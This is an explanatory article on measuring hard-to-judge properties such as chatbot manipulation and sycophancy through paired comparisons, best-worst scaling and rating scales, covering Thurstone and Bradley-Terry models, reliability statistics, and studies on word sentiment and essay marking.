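# Paired comparisons and rating scales for measuring trust, manipulation and sycophancy

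## How choices between two items become a measurement

In a paired comparison, a judge looks at two items and says which has more of some property. In a rating, the more familiar method, the judge looks at one item alone and gives it a number or a category, for example from 1 to 9. Psychologists use both for properties that no instrument can measure directly, such as the excellence of a piece of handwriting or the strength of an opinion. Teachers have since used paired comparison to grade essays, market researchers to rank products, and developers of language models to learn which of two chatbot replies people prefer. No instrument can directly measure trust, manipulation (steering people in ways that get around their own judgment) or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) either.

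When a user mentions a plan to cancel a subscription, a chatbot might reply that most people who cancel regret it within a week, and that the user's children will be the ones who miss out. Researchers cannot directly observe how manipulative this reply is, so they have to infer it from judgments or behaviour. A property of this kind is called a latent construct.

A score for a property such as manipulation needs to be both reliable and valid. It is reliable to the extent that it stays the same when researchers repeat the measurement with other raters or at another time, and valid to the extent that it measures the property it is meant to measure. A score can be reliable without being valid. For example, if raters all react to a pushy tone, they will agree with one another but miss replies that manipulate politely.

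Reliability is fairly easy to estimate, but validity is much harder. Jones and Davies (2023), in *Comparative judgement in education research*, describe two common checks. Researchers can ask experts whether the items bring out the property at all, or correlate the scores with measures that should be related to them and with some that should not. In one study they cite, pupils' mathematics grades predicted their scores on an open-ended mathematics test and their English grades did not, which suggests that the judges were not simply rewarding fluent prose. A similar check for manipulativeness would test whether the scores merely follow the length or rudeness of a reply.

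### What goes wrong with rating scales

A rater who gives the reply about the subscription a 6 out of 9 first has to decide what a 6 means. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, list the problems this causes. One rater gives an item a 7 where another gives it an 8, the same rater gives different scores on different days, and many raters favour one region of the scale, often the middle. The number of steps can also cause trouble, since a coarse scale leaves no room between two neighbouring scores and a very fine one can make scores inconsistent.

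When raters avoid the ends of a scale, or crowd towards the top out of leniency, many items get the same score and the scale no longer separates them. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal*, a review of how managers rate nurses, cautions that bunched scores can also mean the people or items really are alike. We can't tell which explanation is right from the scores alone.

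*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) shows how large these errors can get. Human reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of an AI agent conducting live job interviews. They used nine families of criteria, and the median family got full marks in more than 90% of the recordings. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. When the stricter of them joined in May, the raw scores stopped rising, as if the agent had stopped improving. After adjusting for the reviewers, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations between March and August, so the gap between the two reviewers was larger than the change the firm wanted to detect. The paper is preliminary and covers one firm with three reviewers, so the exact sizes will not carry over to other settings.

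Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, also warn that a person's use of the scale can shift from one day to the next, even after careful training. Ratings can shift within a session too. According to *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings*, a run of weak essays can make the next one look better than it is (a contrast effect) or pull its score down towards the others (an assimilation effect). Similarly, a rater who has just read ten blatantly manipulative replies may judge the eleventh too leniently or too harshly.

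Statistics can repair part of the damage. Zhang and Esposito treat each rating as a sum:

rating = true value + the rater's severity + noise

If several raters score the same batches, an analyst can estimate each rater's severity and subtract it from their scores. This works only if each rater's severity stays constant and no single rater gets the hard cases.

Paired comparison removes rater severity by design, because when one rater compares two replies, their severity affects both equally and cancels. Jones and Davies make this point about lenient and strict examiners, who must choose one script or the other and cannot be generous to both. Only a uniform shift cancels, however. If one rater thinks flattery is manipulative and another objects only to false urgency, they will still disagree about pairs, as they did about ratings.

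### Thurstone's model

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone showed how to turn choices between two items into a scale, starting from the fact that people choose inconsistently. A person shown the same two handwriting samples on several occasions will not always prefer the same one. Thurstone concluded that an item's perceived value varies from one judgment to the next around a most common value, which is the item's score. The scale is laid out so that this variation follows a normal curve. The spread around the score, which Thurstone called the discriminal dispersion, is larger for an ambiguous item.

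In any single comparison the item with the higher perceived value at that moment wins. If two items have nearly the same score, their curves overlap and the weaker one often wins. If the scores are far apart, it hardly ever does. The share of wins therefore carries information about distance, and Thurstone's law turns one into the other:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here S₁ and S₂ are the scores of the two items, σ₁ and σ₂ their dispersions, and r the correlation between their fluctuations in the same judgment. The quantity x₁₂ is the point on the standard normal curve that corresponds to the share of judgments in which item 1 won. It is 0 for a share of 50%, about 0.67 for 75% and about 1.64 for 95%.

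The full law has too many unknowns for most uses, and Thurstone set out five cases with increasingly strong assumptions. Case V, the simplest, assumes that all items vary equally and that their fluctuations are uncorrelated. If the common dispersion is the unit of the scale, the square root becomes √2, and the law shrinks to

S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 · x₁₂

or, read in the other direction,

P(item 1 beats item 2) = Φ((S₁ − S₂) / √2)

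where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns a distance into a probability.

Later users have often forgotten how cautiously Thurstone put this forward. He wrote that Case V's assumption of equal dispersions "should not be made without experimental test". Applying the law to a group requires a second assumption, because the law describes one person judging the same pair repeatedly. In practice, each member of a group judges each pair once, and *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* already used Case V this way. Thurstone thought this safe as long as the group "is not split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features of the items. Raters of chatbot replies may well be split like that, for example over whether an emotional appeal is ever acceptable.

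### The Bradley-Terry model and a worked example

Most current studies use a close relative of Case V. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published it in the 1920s, and Bradley and Terry, whose names it now bears, rediscovered it independently in 1952, as *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) recounts. It gives each item a positive strength γ, and an item's chance of winning is its share of the two strengths:

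P(item 1 beats item 2) = γ₁ / (γ₁ + γ₂)

The odds of item 1 over item 2 are then simply γ₁/γ₂. If the score S is the natural logarithm of the strength, the same formula reads

P(item 1 beats item 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(S₁ − S₂))

In both Thurstone's model and the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that someone chooses one item over another depends only on the difference between the items' scores. Thurstone's model converts that difference into a probability using a normal curve, while the Bradley-Terry model uses a logistic curve, which is easier to compute. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes two major uses of the Bradley-Terry formula in AI. Developers use it to train reward models, which learn from people's choices to predict which reply they would prefer, and to rank language models by how often people prefer their replies.

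Suppose that 20 raters compare three chatbot replies. Fifteen judge A more manipulative than B, and 12 judge B more manipulative than C. The Bradley-Terry model and Thurstone's Case V both predict that raters will judge A more manipulative than C about 82% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds multiply, because γ_A/γ_C is the product of γ_A/γ_B and γ_B/γ_C. The odds of A over B are 15 to 5, or 3, and the odds of B over C are 12 to 8, or 1.5, so the odds of A over C are 4.5, which is a probability of 4.5/5.5, or 82%. Under Case V, the distances add. The normal curve gives a distance of 0.674 for 75% and 0.253 for 60%, and their sum, about 0.93, corresponds to a probability of 82%.

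| Pair | Share of choices | Bradley-Terry odds | Bradley-Terry distance | Thurstone distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 75% (15 of 20) | 3 | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| B over C | 60% (12 of 20) | 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| A over C, predicted | 82% | 4.5 | 1.50 | 1.31 |

The distances in the last two columns differ by a nearly constant factor of about 1.15, so for practical purposes the two models use different units for the same scale. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) also reports nearly identical estimates from the two. Their predictions differ noticeably only at the extremes. If A beats B 95% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time, Bradley-Terry predicts that C will beat A about once in 360 comparisons, while Case V predicts about once in 2,000. Few studies collect enough judgments to detect that difference.

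Suppose the raters then compare A and C directly and choose A 16 times out of 20, or 80%, against a prediction of 82%. An analyst would then fit all three pairs together, which gives 74% for A over B, 59% for B over C and 81% for A over C, each within about a percentage point of the raters' actual choices. The fit is good, but the test is weak because, with 20 raters, chance alone moves such a result by about nine percentage points. Anything from 13 to 19 choices for A would have been unremarkable.

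The small sample would also hide a failure of Case V. Suppose that reply C is so ambiguous that its perceived value varies twice as much as that of the others. The same first two results then predict that A beats C 75% of the time, or 15 times out of 20, and an observed 16 falls between this prediction and the Case V one. By contrast, if a clear majority had preferred C to A, the choices would have formed a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which no set of scores can reproduce.

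Estimating how far apart two items are depends on raters disagreeing. If all 20 had picked A over B, the choices would show that A ranks higher but not by how much. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk show that a unanimous vote, when converted to a distance by itself, gives an infinite value. Fitting all pairs at once eases the problem because comparisons with other items also constrain the distance between A and B. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk also add a mild assumption that very large distances are unlikely, since unanimous votes in small samples otherwise push the scores too far apart.

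### How many pairs to compare

A set of n items has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. Ten replies make 45 pairs, which a few raters can judge in an afternoon. A hundred replies make 4,950, and a thousand make 499,500.

Raters don't have to compare every pair. As Fang and colleagues point out, a table of win probabilities for every pair has n(n − 1)/2 free numbers in it, and the Bradley-Terry model replaces them with n − 1. In the worked example, a chain of comparisons was enough to predict the result for A and C before any rater had compared the two. A sample of pairs is enough as long as it is connected, meaning that some chain of comparisons links every item to every other. If raters compare A only with B, and C only with D, they produce two separate scales and no way to place A relative to C.

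For the scores to be unique and finite, the graph of wins must also be strongly connected, which means that however one divides the items into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) gives this as the exact condition. A reply that wins every comparison has no finite score, however many times raters compare it with others.

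Jones and Davies report that a common guideline for sample size is ten comparisons per item, with other suggestions ranging from five to 17. At ten per item, 100 replies would need about 1,000 comparisons, instead of the 4,950 needed to compare every pair once.

A comparison gives more information when the two items are closely matched. In Jones and Davies' formula for the error of a score, each comparison adds p(1 − p) of information, where p is the chance that the first item wins. A pair at 53% adds 0.25, and a pair at 91% adds only 0.08. A program can therefore be used to choose close pairs as the results come in. Webb and Picinali (2025), in *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, tested several such procedures on simulated judges with up to 32 items. A procedure that kept pairing items with similar scores recovered the true order best, while repeated knockout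 tournaments did no better than random pairs and sometimes did worse. Jones and Davies still advise random pairs for research with real judges, because adaptive choice can inflate scale separation reliability, an estimate of the share of the spread in scores that is not error.

### Best-worst scaling

Best-worst scaling, which Jordan Louviere developed for choice research, gets several comparisons out of one question. A rater sees a small set of items, usually four, and picks the one with the most of the property and the one with the least. If a rater judges reply A the most manipulative of four replies and reply D the least, then A ranks above B, C and D, and both B and C rank above D. These two choices give the order of five of the six pairs, all except B and C.

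The simplest score needs no model at all:

score = (times chosen as most − times chosen as least) / times shown

The score ranges from −1 to 1. If a reply appears in eight sets, and raters choose it as the most manipulative five times and the least manipulative once, it scores (5 − 1)/8, or 0.5.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad describe designs with one and a half to two sets per item. For 100 replies, that means up to 200 sets. If one rater answers each set, 200 sets yield 1,000 implied comparisons, which matches the guideline of ten per item. These are slightly less informative than 1,000 separate judgments, because every five come from the same two answers by the same rater. The simple score also doesn't adjust for which other items are in a set. A mildly manipulative reply will look bad if it happens to be grouped with harmless ones, so each item has to appear in several different sets.

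The other drawback is the amount raters have to read. Kiritchenko and Mohammad used single words and short phrases, and a rater can take in four of those at a glance. Four long chatbot conversations are much harder to keep in mind.

### Checking whether the scores repeat

Split-half reliability estimates how similar the scores would be if they came from another batch of judgments. An analyst randomly divides the judgments into two halves, computes scores from each half, and correlates the two sets of scores. One random split can give a high correlation by chance, so researchers repeat the process, typically 100 times, and report the average or the median. A value near 1 means that both halves put the items in nearly the same places. Jones and Davies divide the raters into two groups instead of the individual judgments, which also tests whether the result depends on who took part.

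Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between individual raters, corrected for chance. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. In the example with three replies, two raters picked at random would disagree about 41% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Alpha is therefore about 0.18, which seems very low.

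Yet the pooled choices of those same raters put the three replies in a consistent order. Alpha measures how closely individual raters agree with one another, while split-half reliability measures how consistent the scores are when many raters' choices are pooled. With enough raters, scores can be very stable while alpha stays low, especially when the items are close together and raters have good reason to hesitate between them. Seeing only one of the two figures can therefore easily lead readers to the wrong conclusion about a study. Neither figure measures validity, since both can be high when all the raters share the same misunderstanding.

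### The missing zero and anchor questions

With reply C set at 0, the Bradley-Terry scores in the worked example are 1.50 for A, 0.41 for B and 0 for C. Adding 10 to each score gives 11.50, 10.41 and 10, but the differences are unchanged, so the model still predicts 75%, 60% and 82%. Because every prediction depends only on differences, collecting more comparisons can't help distinguish these versions. Thurstone called the origin of the scale arbitrary, and Fang and colleagues list the usual conventions for setting it, such as giving one item a score of 0 or making all scores add up to 0.

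So the scale has no zero point that marks the absence of manipulation. The 20 raters would make the same choices whether all three replies were outrageous, with A the worst, or all three were honest advice, with A slightly too insistent. Subtracting one judgment from another removes whatever the two have in common, which includes how manipulative the replies are overall as well as the raters' severity.

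The usual remedy is to add an anchor question, an absolute question that ties the relative scale to a fixed point. For the chatbot replies, it could be "Is this reply manipulative at all?" Suppose 15 of the 20 raters say yes for A, 10 for B and 8 for C. One can treat the threshold between manipulative and not manipulative as a fourth item and count each yes as a win over it. B wins half the time, so the threshold has the same score as B. Setting that score to 0 gives 1.10 for A, 0 for B and −0.41 for C. The distances between the replies have not changed, but a positive score now means that a reply is above the threshold for manipulative, and a negative score means that it is below.

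Orme (2009), in *Anchored Scaling in MaxDiff Using Dual Response*, describes a version for best-worst scaling that Louviere devised. After each set of four items, respondents also answer an anchor question about whether all, some or none of them are important. Orme, who works for the company that sells the survey software, tested it on 24 features of drive-through restaurants. A first group of respondents judged all 24. New groups then saw either only the 12 strongest features or only the 12 weakest. Ordinary best-worst choices could not have shown that one half outranked the other, because nobody in the new groups saw features from both. With the anchor question, the scores from respondents who had first named important features in their own words placed all 12 strong features above all 12 weak ones and closely matched the first group's scores (R² of 0.95). The extra question took about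 three seconds each time.

An alternative is to ask direct questions about the items after participants have made all their choices. Schramm and Lichters (2024), in *Incentive alignment in anchored MaxDiff yields superior predictive validity*, compared the two forms with 448 people choosing among video games and found no significant difference in how well they predicted later choices. Predictions were better when participants had a chance of receiving the game they picked, with hit rates of about 65%, compared with about 48% when the questions were hypothetical.

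Anchor questions, however, bring back differences in how people use a scale. People can have different thresholds for "manipulative", and a strict rater can now say no to every item. Orme therefore chose the word "anchored" over "absolute", and concedes that the method gives up some of the protection against these differences. Ratings have the same problem, known as rater severity. *Rating the Raters* (2026) models severity in judgments of hate speech, where a rater with a higher threshold is less likely to see hateful features in the same comment. Such a model can adjust the anchor answers if raters judge overlapping sets of items, but the order and distances from the paired comparisons don't need this adjustment.

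Researchers can also include items whose standing is already known. Jones and Davies describe studies that mixed new scripts with official boundary scripts, which mark the lowest acceptable work for a grade. Each comparison with a boundary script helps to place the new scripts against the national standard. A study of manipulation could do the same with a few replies that experts have judged to be borderline. The experts would have to agree on what counts as borderline, and they can only do that by judging those replies one at a time.

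## Word sentiment and word meaning: the same words judged both ways

In theory, comparison cancels out rater severity, but experiments are needed to measure how much steadier the scores become. Words are convenient for this because a rater can judge one in seconds and psychologists have been collecting ratings of words for decades. The main experiments used best-worst scaling instead of single pairs.

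### The same number of answers from each method

Kiritchenko and Mohammad measured sentiment, meaning how positive or negative a term is, for 3,207 English words and phrases. Of these, 1,621 were single words, and the rest were phrases that added a negator ("no", "never"), a modal verb ("might", "should") or a degree adverb ("very", "fairly") to those words. The raters were native English speakers in the United States who did small paid tasks online.

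On the rating scale, 20 workers scored each term from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive), and the average became the term's score. For best-worst scaling, the researchers built 6,414 sets of four terms, with each term in eight sets. Ten workers picked the most positive and the most negative term in each set. Each method produced about 64,000 answers, and both used the same check questions to screen out careless workers.

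Workers saw each term 80 times in the best-worst task but only 20 times on the rating scale, so the same number of answers did not take the same effort.

The split-half reliability was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Both figures are high, but best-worst scaling needed fewer answers to reach 0.95, with three per term in each half compared with ten for the rating scale.

The gap widens as the number of answers per term falls, especially at five or fewer. The Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts how reliability changes with the number of judgments, gives a rough estimate of its size. If ten ratings per term give a reliability of 0.95, three should give about 0.85. A project limited to three answers per term is then choosing between methods with reliabilities of roughly 0.85 and 0.95.

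For the same total number of best-worst answers, reliability was about the same with one, one and a half or two sets per term, so it made little difference whether extra answers came from new sets or from more workers on the same sets.

### Simple words and awkward phrases

The overall figures hide large differences between types of term:

| Type of term | Number of terms | Best-worst reliability | Rating reliability |
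|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 1,621 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Phrases with a degree adverb | 724 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Phrases with a modal verb | 418 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Phrases with a negator | 444 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Positive phrases with a negator | 83 | 0.79 | 0.17 |

For single words, the choice of method hardly matters. For positive phrases with a negator, such as "not hurt" or "nothing wrong", rating-scale scores are barely reproducible. Part of the drop occurs because these phrases are probably all mildly positive, and items that lie close together are hard to put in a stable order. But that affects both methods, and best-worst scaling still reached 0.79. Best-worst scaling may do better because a rater who sees "nothing wrong" alone has to decide whether the absence of something bad counts as good, and how good, while the phrase is easier to place next to "very happy" and "never safe".

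Kiritchenko and Mohammad also checked whether raters were consistent over time. Workers rated 180 of the terms twice, from a few minutes to a few days apart, and gave a different answer 37% of the time. These changes averaged 1.27 points, so most were a single step on the nine-step scale. Changes became more common as the interval grew. Ratings of single words changed more often than ratings of phrases, but the changes for phrases were larger, averaging two points or more for 12 of the 90 repeated phrases.

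This result shows that ratings drift, but it can't show that comparisons drift less, because the researchers did not repeat the best-worst questions with the same workers. Thurstone's model assumes that people also change their minds about close pairs.

Two studies of tweets tested whether comparisons have a greater advantage over ratings when the material is harder to judge. In *Annotating affective dimensions in user-generated content* (2021), 18 people judged 300 Dutch tweets using rating scales, paired comparisons and best-worst scaling. Raters agreed most when they used best-worst scaling. Its advantage was smallest for valence (how pleasant the emotion is) and largest for dominance (how much in control the person seems), which is harder to judge.

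Wood, McCrae and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Emotion Annotation Approaches for Text*, compared a 5-point scale with single pairs on 2,019 English tweets and got a more mixed result. Raters agreed better on the scale than on pairs for valence (how pleasant the emotion is) and arousal (how excited or calm it is). Agreement on the scale dropped for dominance and especially for surprise. Wood and colleagues had to devise a separate measure of disagreement for each format, so their figures are only roughly comparable. Still, in both studies comparison did relatively better on the properties that people find hard to judge, and manipulativeness is surely closer to dominance than to valence in how hard it is to judge.

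### Predicting how fast people recognise a word

All of these results are about reliability or agreement. In *When is best-worst best?*, Hollis and Westbury (2018) used reaction times to test validity. In a lexical decision task, people see a string of letters and decide as fast as they can whether it is a word. Meaning affects their speed, so a good measure of a word's meaning should help predict how fast they respond.

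Hollis and Westbury collected best-worst judgments of 1,040 words on four properties: valence, arousal, concreteness (whether people can see or touch the thing) and age of acquisition (how old people think they were when they learned the word). They compared the results with published scores for the same words, which came from free numerical estimates for age of acquisition and from rating scales for the other three properties.

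| Property | Earlier format | Correlation with decision times, best-worst | Correlation with decision times, earlier format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of acquisition | Numerical estimate | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Arousal | 9-point scale | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Concreteness | 5-point scale | −0.23 | −0.21 |
| Valence | 9-point scale | −0.27 | −0.27 |

A minus sign means that people recognise words with higher scores faster. Best-worst scaling did clearly better on age of acquisition, where its scores explained 44% of the variation in decision times, compared with 35% for the numerical estimates. The best-worst scores also improved predictions that already used the estimates and six other properties, such as word length and frequency. Adding the estimates to the best-worst scores did not improve predictions. Hollis and Westbury found the same pattern in the time people took to read words aloud and in a separate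 set of British decision times.

The other results were less clear. The advantage for arousal disappeared once the analysis included the other properties. The two sets of concreteness scores predicted lexical decisions equally well, but the best-worst scores better predicted how fast people judge a word to be concrete or abstract.

For valence, best-worst scaling did better with up to four answers per word, the two formats tied at eight, and ratings did better at 16. Ratings also had slightly smaller prediction errors overall. Valence is essentially what Kiritchenko and Mohammad called sentiment, but their study found best-worst scaling more reliable than ratings.

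One weakness of the comparison is that the best-worst scores were new, while the others came from earlier studies with different participants. Hollis and Westbury doubt that this explains the results, since best-worst scaling did better on arousal even though both sets of arousal scores came from online workers. Another weakness is that, for each property, they chose the best-worst scoring formula that correlated most strongly with lexical decision times, which slightly favored their method. They report that the formulas differed very little. Applying the same formulas to the old ratings and estimates did not reliably improve the predictions, so the advantage seems to come from the question people answered rather than from how their answers were scored.

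### When more data don't close the gap

Hollis and Westbury tested whether the two formats measure the same thing and differ only in noise. If so, averaging enough judgments should make them equally good, though the noisier format would need more. They drew random samples of one to 16 answers per word and checked how well each sample predicted decision times. For age of acquisition, arousal and concreteness, the two formats seemed to level off at different accuracies. They concluded that the formats produce different kinds of data and that noise cannot be the whole explanation.

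The argument is sound, but it depends on where the curves would level off. Hollis and Westbury judged this by eye and concede that they had too few numerical estimates to locate that format's ceiling accurately.

In Kiritchenko and Mohammad's data, too, the two formats seem to put some phrases in a different order, however many people answer. With all the answers included, the best-worst and rating scores had a rank correlation of 0.93. Given how reliable each set of scores was, noise alone should have lowered the correlation only to about 0.98. For phrases with a negator, the correlation was 0.74, compared with the roughly 0.91 expected from noise alone.

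Arousal ratings gave the strangest result, predicting decision times no better with 16 answers per word than with one. Hollis and Westbury suggest that arousal has several aspects, and that a person rating one word at a time switches between them. "Orgasm" and "revolver", for example, are both arousing, but in different ways. Seeing four words side by side may lead the rater to judge them on an aspect they share. The researchers offer this only as a guess after the fact, and they also give an explanation less favourable to best-worst scoring. The ratings may capture arousal correctly and arousal may have no effect on word recognition, in which case the best-worst scores predict better because they also reflect some other property.

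Hollis and Westbury could check whether other properties of a word influenced judgments of its age of acquisition, because records exist of when children learn words. The best-worst scores correlated more strongly with word length than the numerical estimates did (0.50 against 0.44), so people choosing among four words may have used length as a shortcut. Hollis and Westbury compared both sets of scores with parents' reports, picture-naming ages, school word lists and vocabulary tests. Neither set was reliably closer to any of these, and both correlated at 0.67 with the largest, the vocabulary tests.

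Best-worst scores predicted reading speed better than ratings did, but did not match the ages at which children learn words any better, so which format is more valid depends on what the scores are for. A psychologist explaining reading speed should prefer the best-worst scores, but someone studying how children learn vocabulary has no reason to.

Mohammad (2018), in *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance*, found even larger differences on 13,915 words that earlier researchers had rated on a 9-point scale. His best-worst scores were more reliable for all three properties. For dominance, their reliability was 0.91, compared with 0.77 for the older ratings. The two sets of dominance scores correlated at only 0.33, far too low for noise to explain. Dominance and valence correlated at 0.72 in the older ratings but at 0.46 in the best-worst scores for the same words.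 Mohammad suspects that the earlier raters did not fully grasp the difference between the two properties. The two studies also used different instructions and raters, so the rating format may not be responsible. Raters of chatbot replies could make a similar mistake by marking replies they dislike as manipulative.

### What the extra reliability costs

Raising reliability from 0.95 to 0.98 makes very little difference to most research that relates word scores to something else. Noise in the scores multiplies a correlation by the square root of their reliability, so a true correlation of 0.50 would come out as 0.487 at a reliability of 0.95 and 0.495 at 0.98. The increase from 0.59 to 0.66 for age of acquisition is much bigger than this change in reliability could produce.

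The gain matters more for telling similar items apart. The typical error in a score falls from about 22% to 14% of the spread between items. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a rating study would need about 26 raters per term instead of ten to achieve the same. The smaller error would help researchers comparing two slightly different versions of a chatbot, and anyone scoring tens of thousands of words, who could collect fewer answers. Hollis and Westbury paid online workers one cent per best-worst question, which took about three seconds. They collected 18,200 answers for each of the two properties they studied online, for about $180 per property. They estimate that eight to 16 answers per word are enough, while researchers using ratings or numerical estimates usually collect 20 to 25.

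However, Wood and colleagues found from the time stamps in Kiritchenko and Mohammad's data that a best-worst question took about twice as long as a rating. Three best-worst answers therefore take about as long as six ratings, which is still less time than the ten ratings needed for the same reliability. On tweets, Wood and colleagues estimate that a best-worst question took three to three and a half times as long as a rating on a 5-point scale. If best-worst scaling again needed 30% as many answers, it would save little or no time. Comparing a single pair took about as long as a rating.

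Best-worst scaling is even less efficient when the property is subtle and rare. Glenn, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *The Viability of Best-worst Scaling and Categorical Data Label Annotation Tasks*, had four linguists look for implicit bias in messages praising a colleague, such as "You're a great engineer for a woman!" Labelling 107 sentences by type of bias took each linguist about 45 minutes, while best-worst scaling of the same sentences took about three and a half hours. In a larger collection, only 452 of 4,224 sentences showed any bias. At that rate, about six in ten random sets of four would contain no biased sentences, so raters would have no bias to compare. Glenn and colleagues avoided this by comparing only sentences the linguists had flagged. The share of linguists who flagged a sentence correlated at 0.72 with its best-worst score, so the quicker labelling had already produced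 much of the same ranking.

Language models can also make best-worst choices, which could change these costs. *You are an expert annotator* (2024) explores this approach for emotion intensity.

A better rating scale may close the gap with less effort. *Baby Bear* (2024) reports that changing only the layout of the scale changed how consistently people ranked reviews by sentiment. In *NRC VAD Lexicon v2*, Mohammad (2025) returned to ratings to add about 35,000 words and phrases to his list. He used about eight raters per term and a 7-point scale with a label on every step, such as "moderately positive feelings". The split-half reliabilities were 0.99 for valence, 0.98 for arousal and 0.96 for dominance, all higher than he had obtained with best-worst scaling in 2018. The words were different, and he told raters to choose the answer most English speakers would agree with, which probably raised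 agreement. Even so, ratings can clearly exceed the 0.95 that Kiritchenko and Mohammad found, and labelling every step of a scale takes almost no effort.

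## School essays ranked by teachers and examiners

Essays are harder to judge than words, because they take minutes to read and a well-argued essay may be clumsily written or factually wrong. Examiners in England have long relied on marking schemes, which list what earns marks and how many. In the 2000s, some researchers there began to argue that examiners should compare essays instead. They first reported extremely high reliabilities, but later tests showed that the way the software chose pairs had partly inflated them.

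### Why examiners turned to comparison

Marking schemes in England grew much longer in the 1980s and 1990s (Kimbell, 2021, *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*). The longer lists took more time to apply, and exam boards warned that they could not report on so many criteria with any accuracy.

*Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) describes how examiners marked a geography essay out of 15 using three documents: a general description of three levels, a list of facts that pupils might mention, and a description of the levels for that question. Seven marks were for knowledge and eight for skills such as analysis, but the scheme barely explained how these fitted into the levels. On a similar question, the reliability between markers was only 0.59. Whitehouse and Pollitt suspect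 that each examiner combined the three documents differently.

Alastair Pollitt, a former research director at the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, argued in 2004 that written descriptions cannot set a fixed standard. Examiners who apply a description compare the essay with others they remember, and each examiner remembers different ones. Pollitt proposed showing examiners two real essays and asking which was better.

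### How adaptive pairing works

Researchers at Goldsmiths, University of London, first tried paired comparison with 20 design portfolios on paper. Six judges made 40 comparisons each and often had to wait for a portfolio that another judge was reading. The resulting order correlated at 0.89 with an earlier one, so the researchers kept the method and moved it online. In the main trial, reported in 2009, 28 judges made 3,416 comparisons of 357 digital portfolios. This was about 19 comparisons per portfolio and only 5% of all possible pairs.

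In this method, which Pollitt called adaptive comparative judgement, the software chose the pairs in rounds, and each portfolio appeared at least once per round. It paired them at random in the first round. In the next three, it matched portfolios with the same number of wins, as in a Swiss chess tournament. From then on, it used a form of the Bradley-Terry model to calculate provisional scores after each round, and matched portfolios whose scores were about 0.67 apart. At that distance, the better portfolio has odds of about 2 to 1 of winning. Such a comparison gives about 90% as much information as an even one, and the judges could still tell the two portfolios apart.

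### Scale separation reliability

Pollitt summarised the results with scale separation reliability. The scores in a comparison study vary partly because some essays are better than others and partly because of error. The model gives each score a standard error, and the average of the squared standard errors (the mean squared error) estimates how much of the variance is error. What remains, as a share of the total, is the reliability:

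scale separation reliability = (observed variance of the scores − mean squared error) / observed variance of the scores

Suppose five essays have scores of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, each with a standard error of about 0.7. The variance of the scores is 2.5 and the squared standard error is about 0.5, so the reliability is (2.5 − 0.5)/2.5, or 0.80.

In Whitehouse and Pollitt's study, 23 teachers and examiners made 3,519 comparisons of 564 geography essays. The scores had a standard deviation of 4.96 and a typical error of 0.81. Squaring these gives a variance of 24.6 and a mean squared error of 0.66, so the reliability is 0.97.

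Unlike split-half reliability, this statistic doesn't require splitting the judgments, but it relies on the model's standard errors. If the model underestimates the error or overestimates the spread of the scores, the reliability estimate will be too high.

### How noise came to look like real differences

The first adaptive studies all reported very high reliability: 0.95 in the Goldsmiths trial, 0.97 in the geography study, and 0.96 in a study of 1,000 pieces of children's writing. Yet the geography scores correlated at only 0.63 with the marks the same essays received in the exam. Noise in the marks partly explains the low correlation. If the marks had a reliability of 0.59 and the comparisons 0.97, the two would correlate at about 0.76 even if they measured exactly the same quality.

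Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, tested the reliability statistic on simulated judgments, where the true scores are known. They found that adaptive pairing can inflate it substantially. It could exceed 0.8, which would suggest a reliable ranking, even when the judgments were random.

For example, suppose that four essays are equally good and judges compare only A with B, B with C, and C with D, ten times each. By luck, A beats B six times, B beats C six times, and C beats D six times. Each result gives odds of 1.5, and the odds multiply, so the model predicts that A will beat D with odds of about 3.4, or 77% of the time. If judges compared A and D directly, A would win about half the time, and the scores would move closer together. But adaptive software rarely pairs A with D, because their provisional scores are far apart.

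The effect of early luck also grows. An essay that wins its first few comparisons by chance is then paired with other early winners, and another lucky win raises its score further because the opponent's score is already high. Later comparisons between essays with similar scores split about evenly. The model predicts this whether the full range of scores is wide or narrow, so these results do little to correct an inflated range.

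The standard errors don't reveal the problem, because the model calculates them from how evenly matched the pairs appear to be, and adaptive pairs always appear evenly matched. In the example with five essays, doubling every score raises the variance from 2.5 to 10. If the standard errors stay the same, the reliability rises from 0.80 to 0.95, although the judges have provided no new information.

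The software company, Digital Assess, found signs of the same problem in real essays. Kimbell reports that two panels of judges separately ranked the same essays for the International Baccalaureate. The scale separation reliability was 0.95, but the two panels' results correlated at only 0.64. In two mathematics studies using the same software, however, reliabilities were around 0.9 and separate panels correlated at 0.86 and 0.87. The inflation therefore varies a great deal between studies, and readers cannot tell how large it is from the reliability statistic alone.

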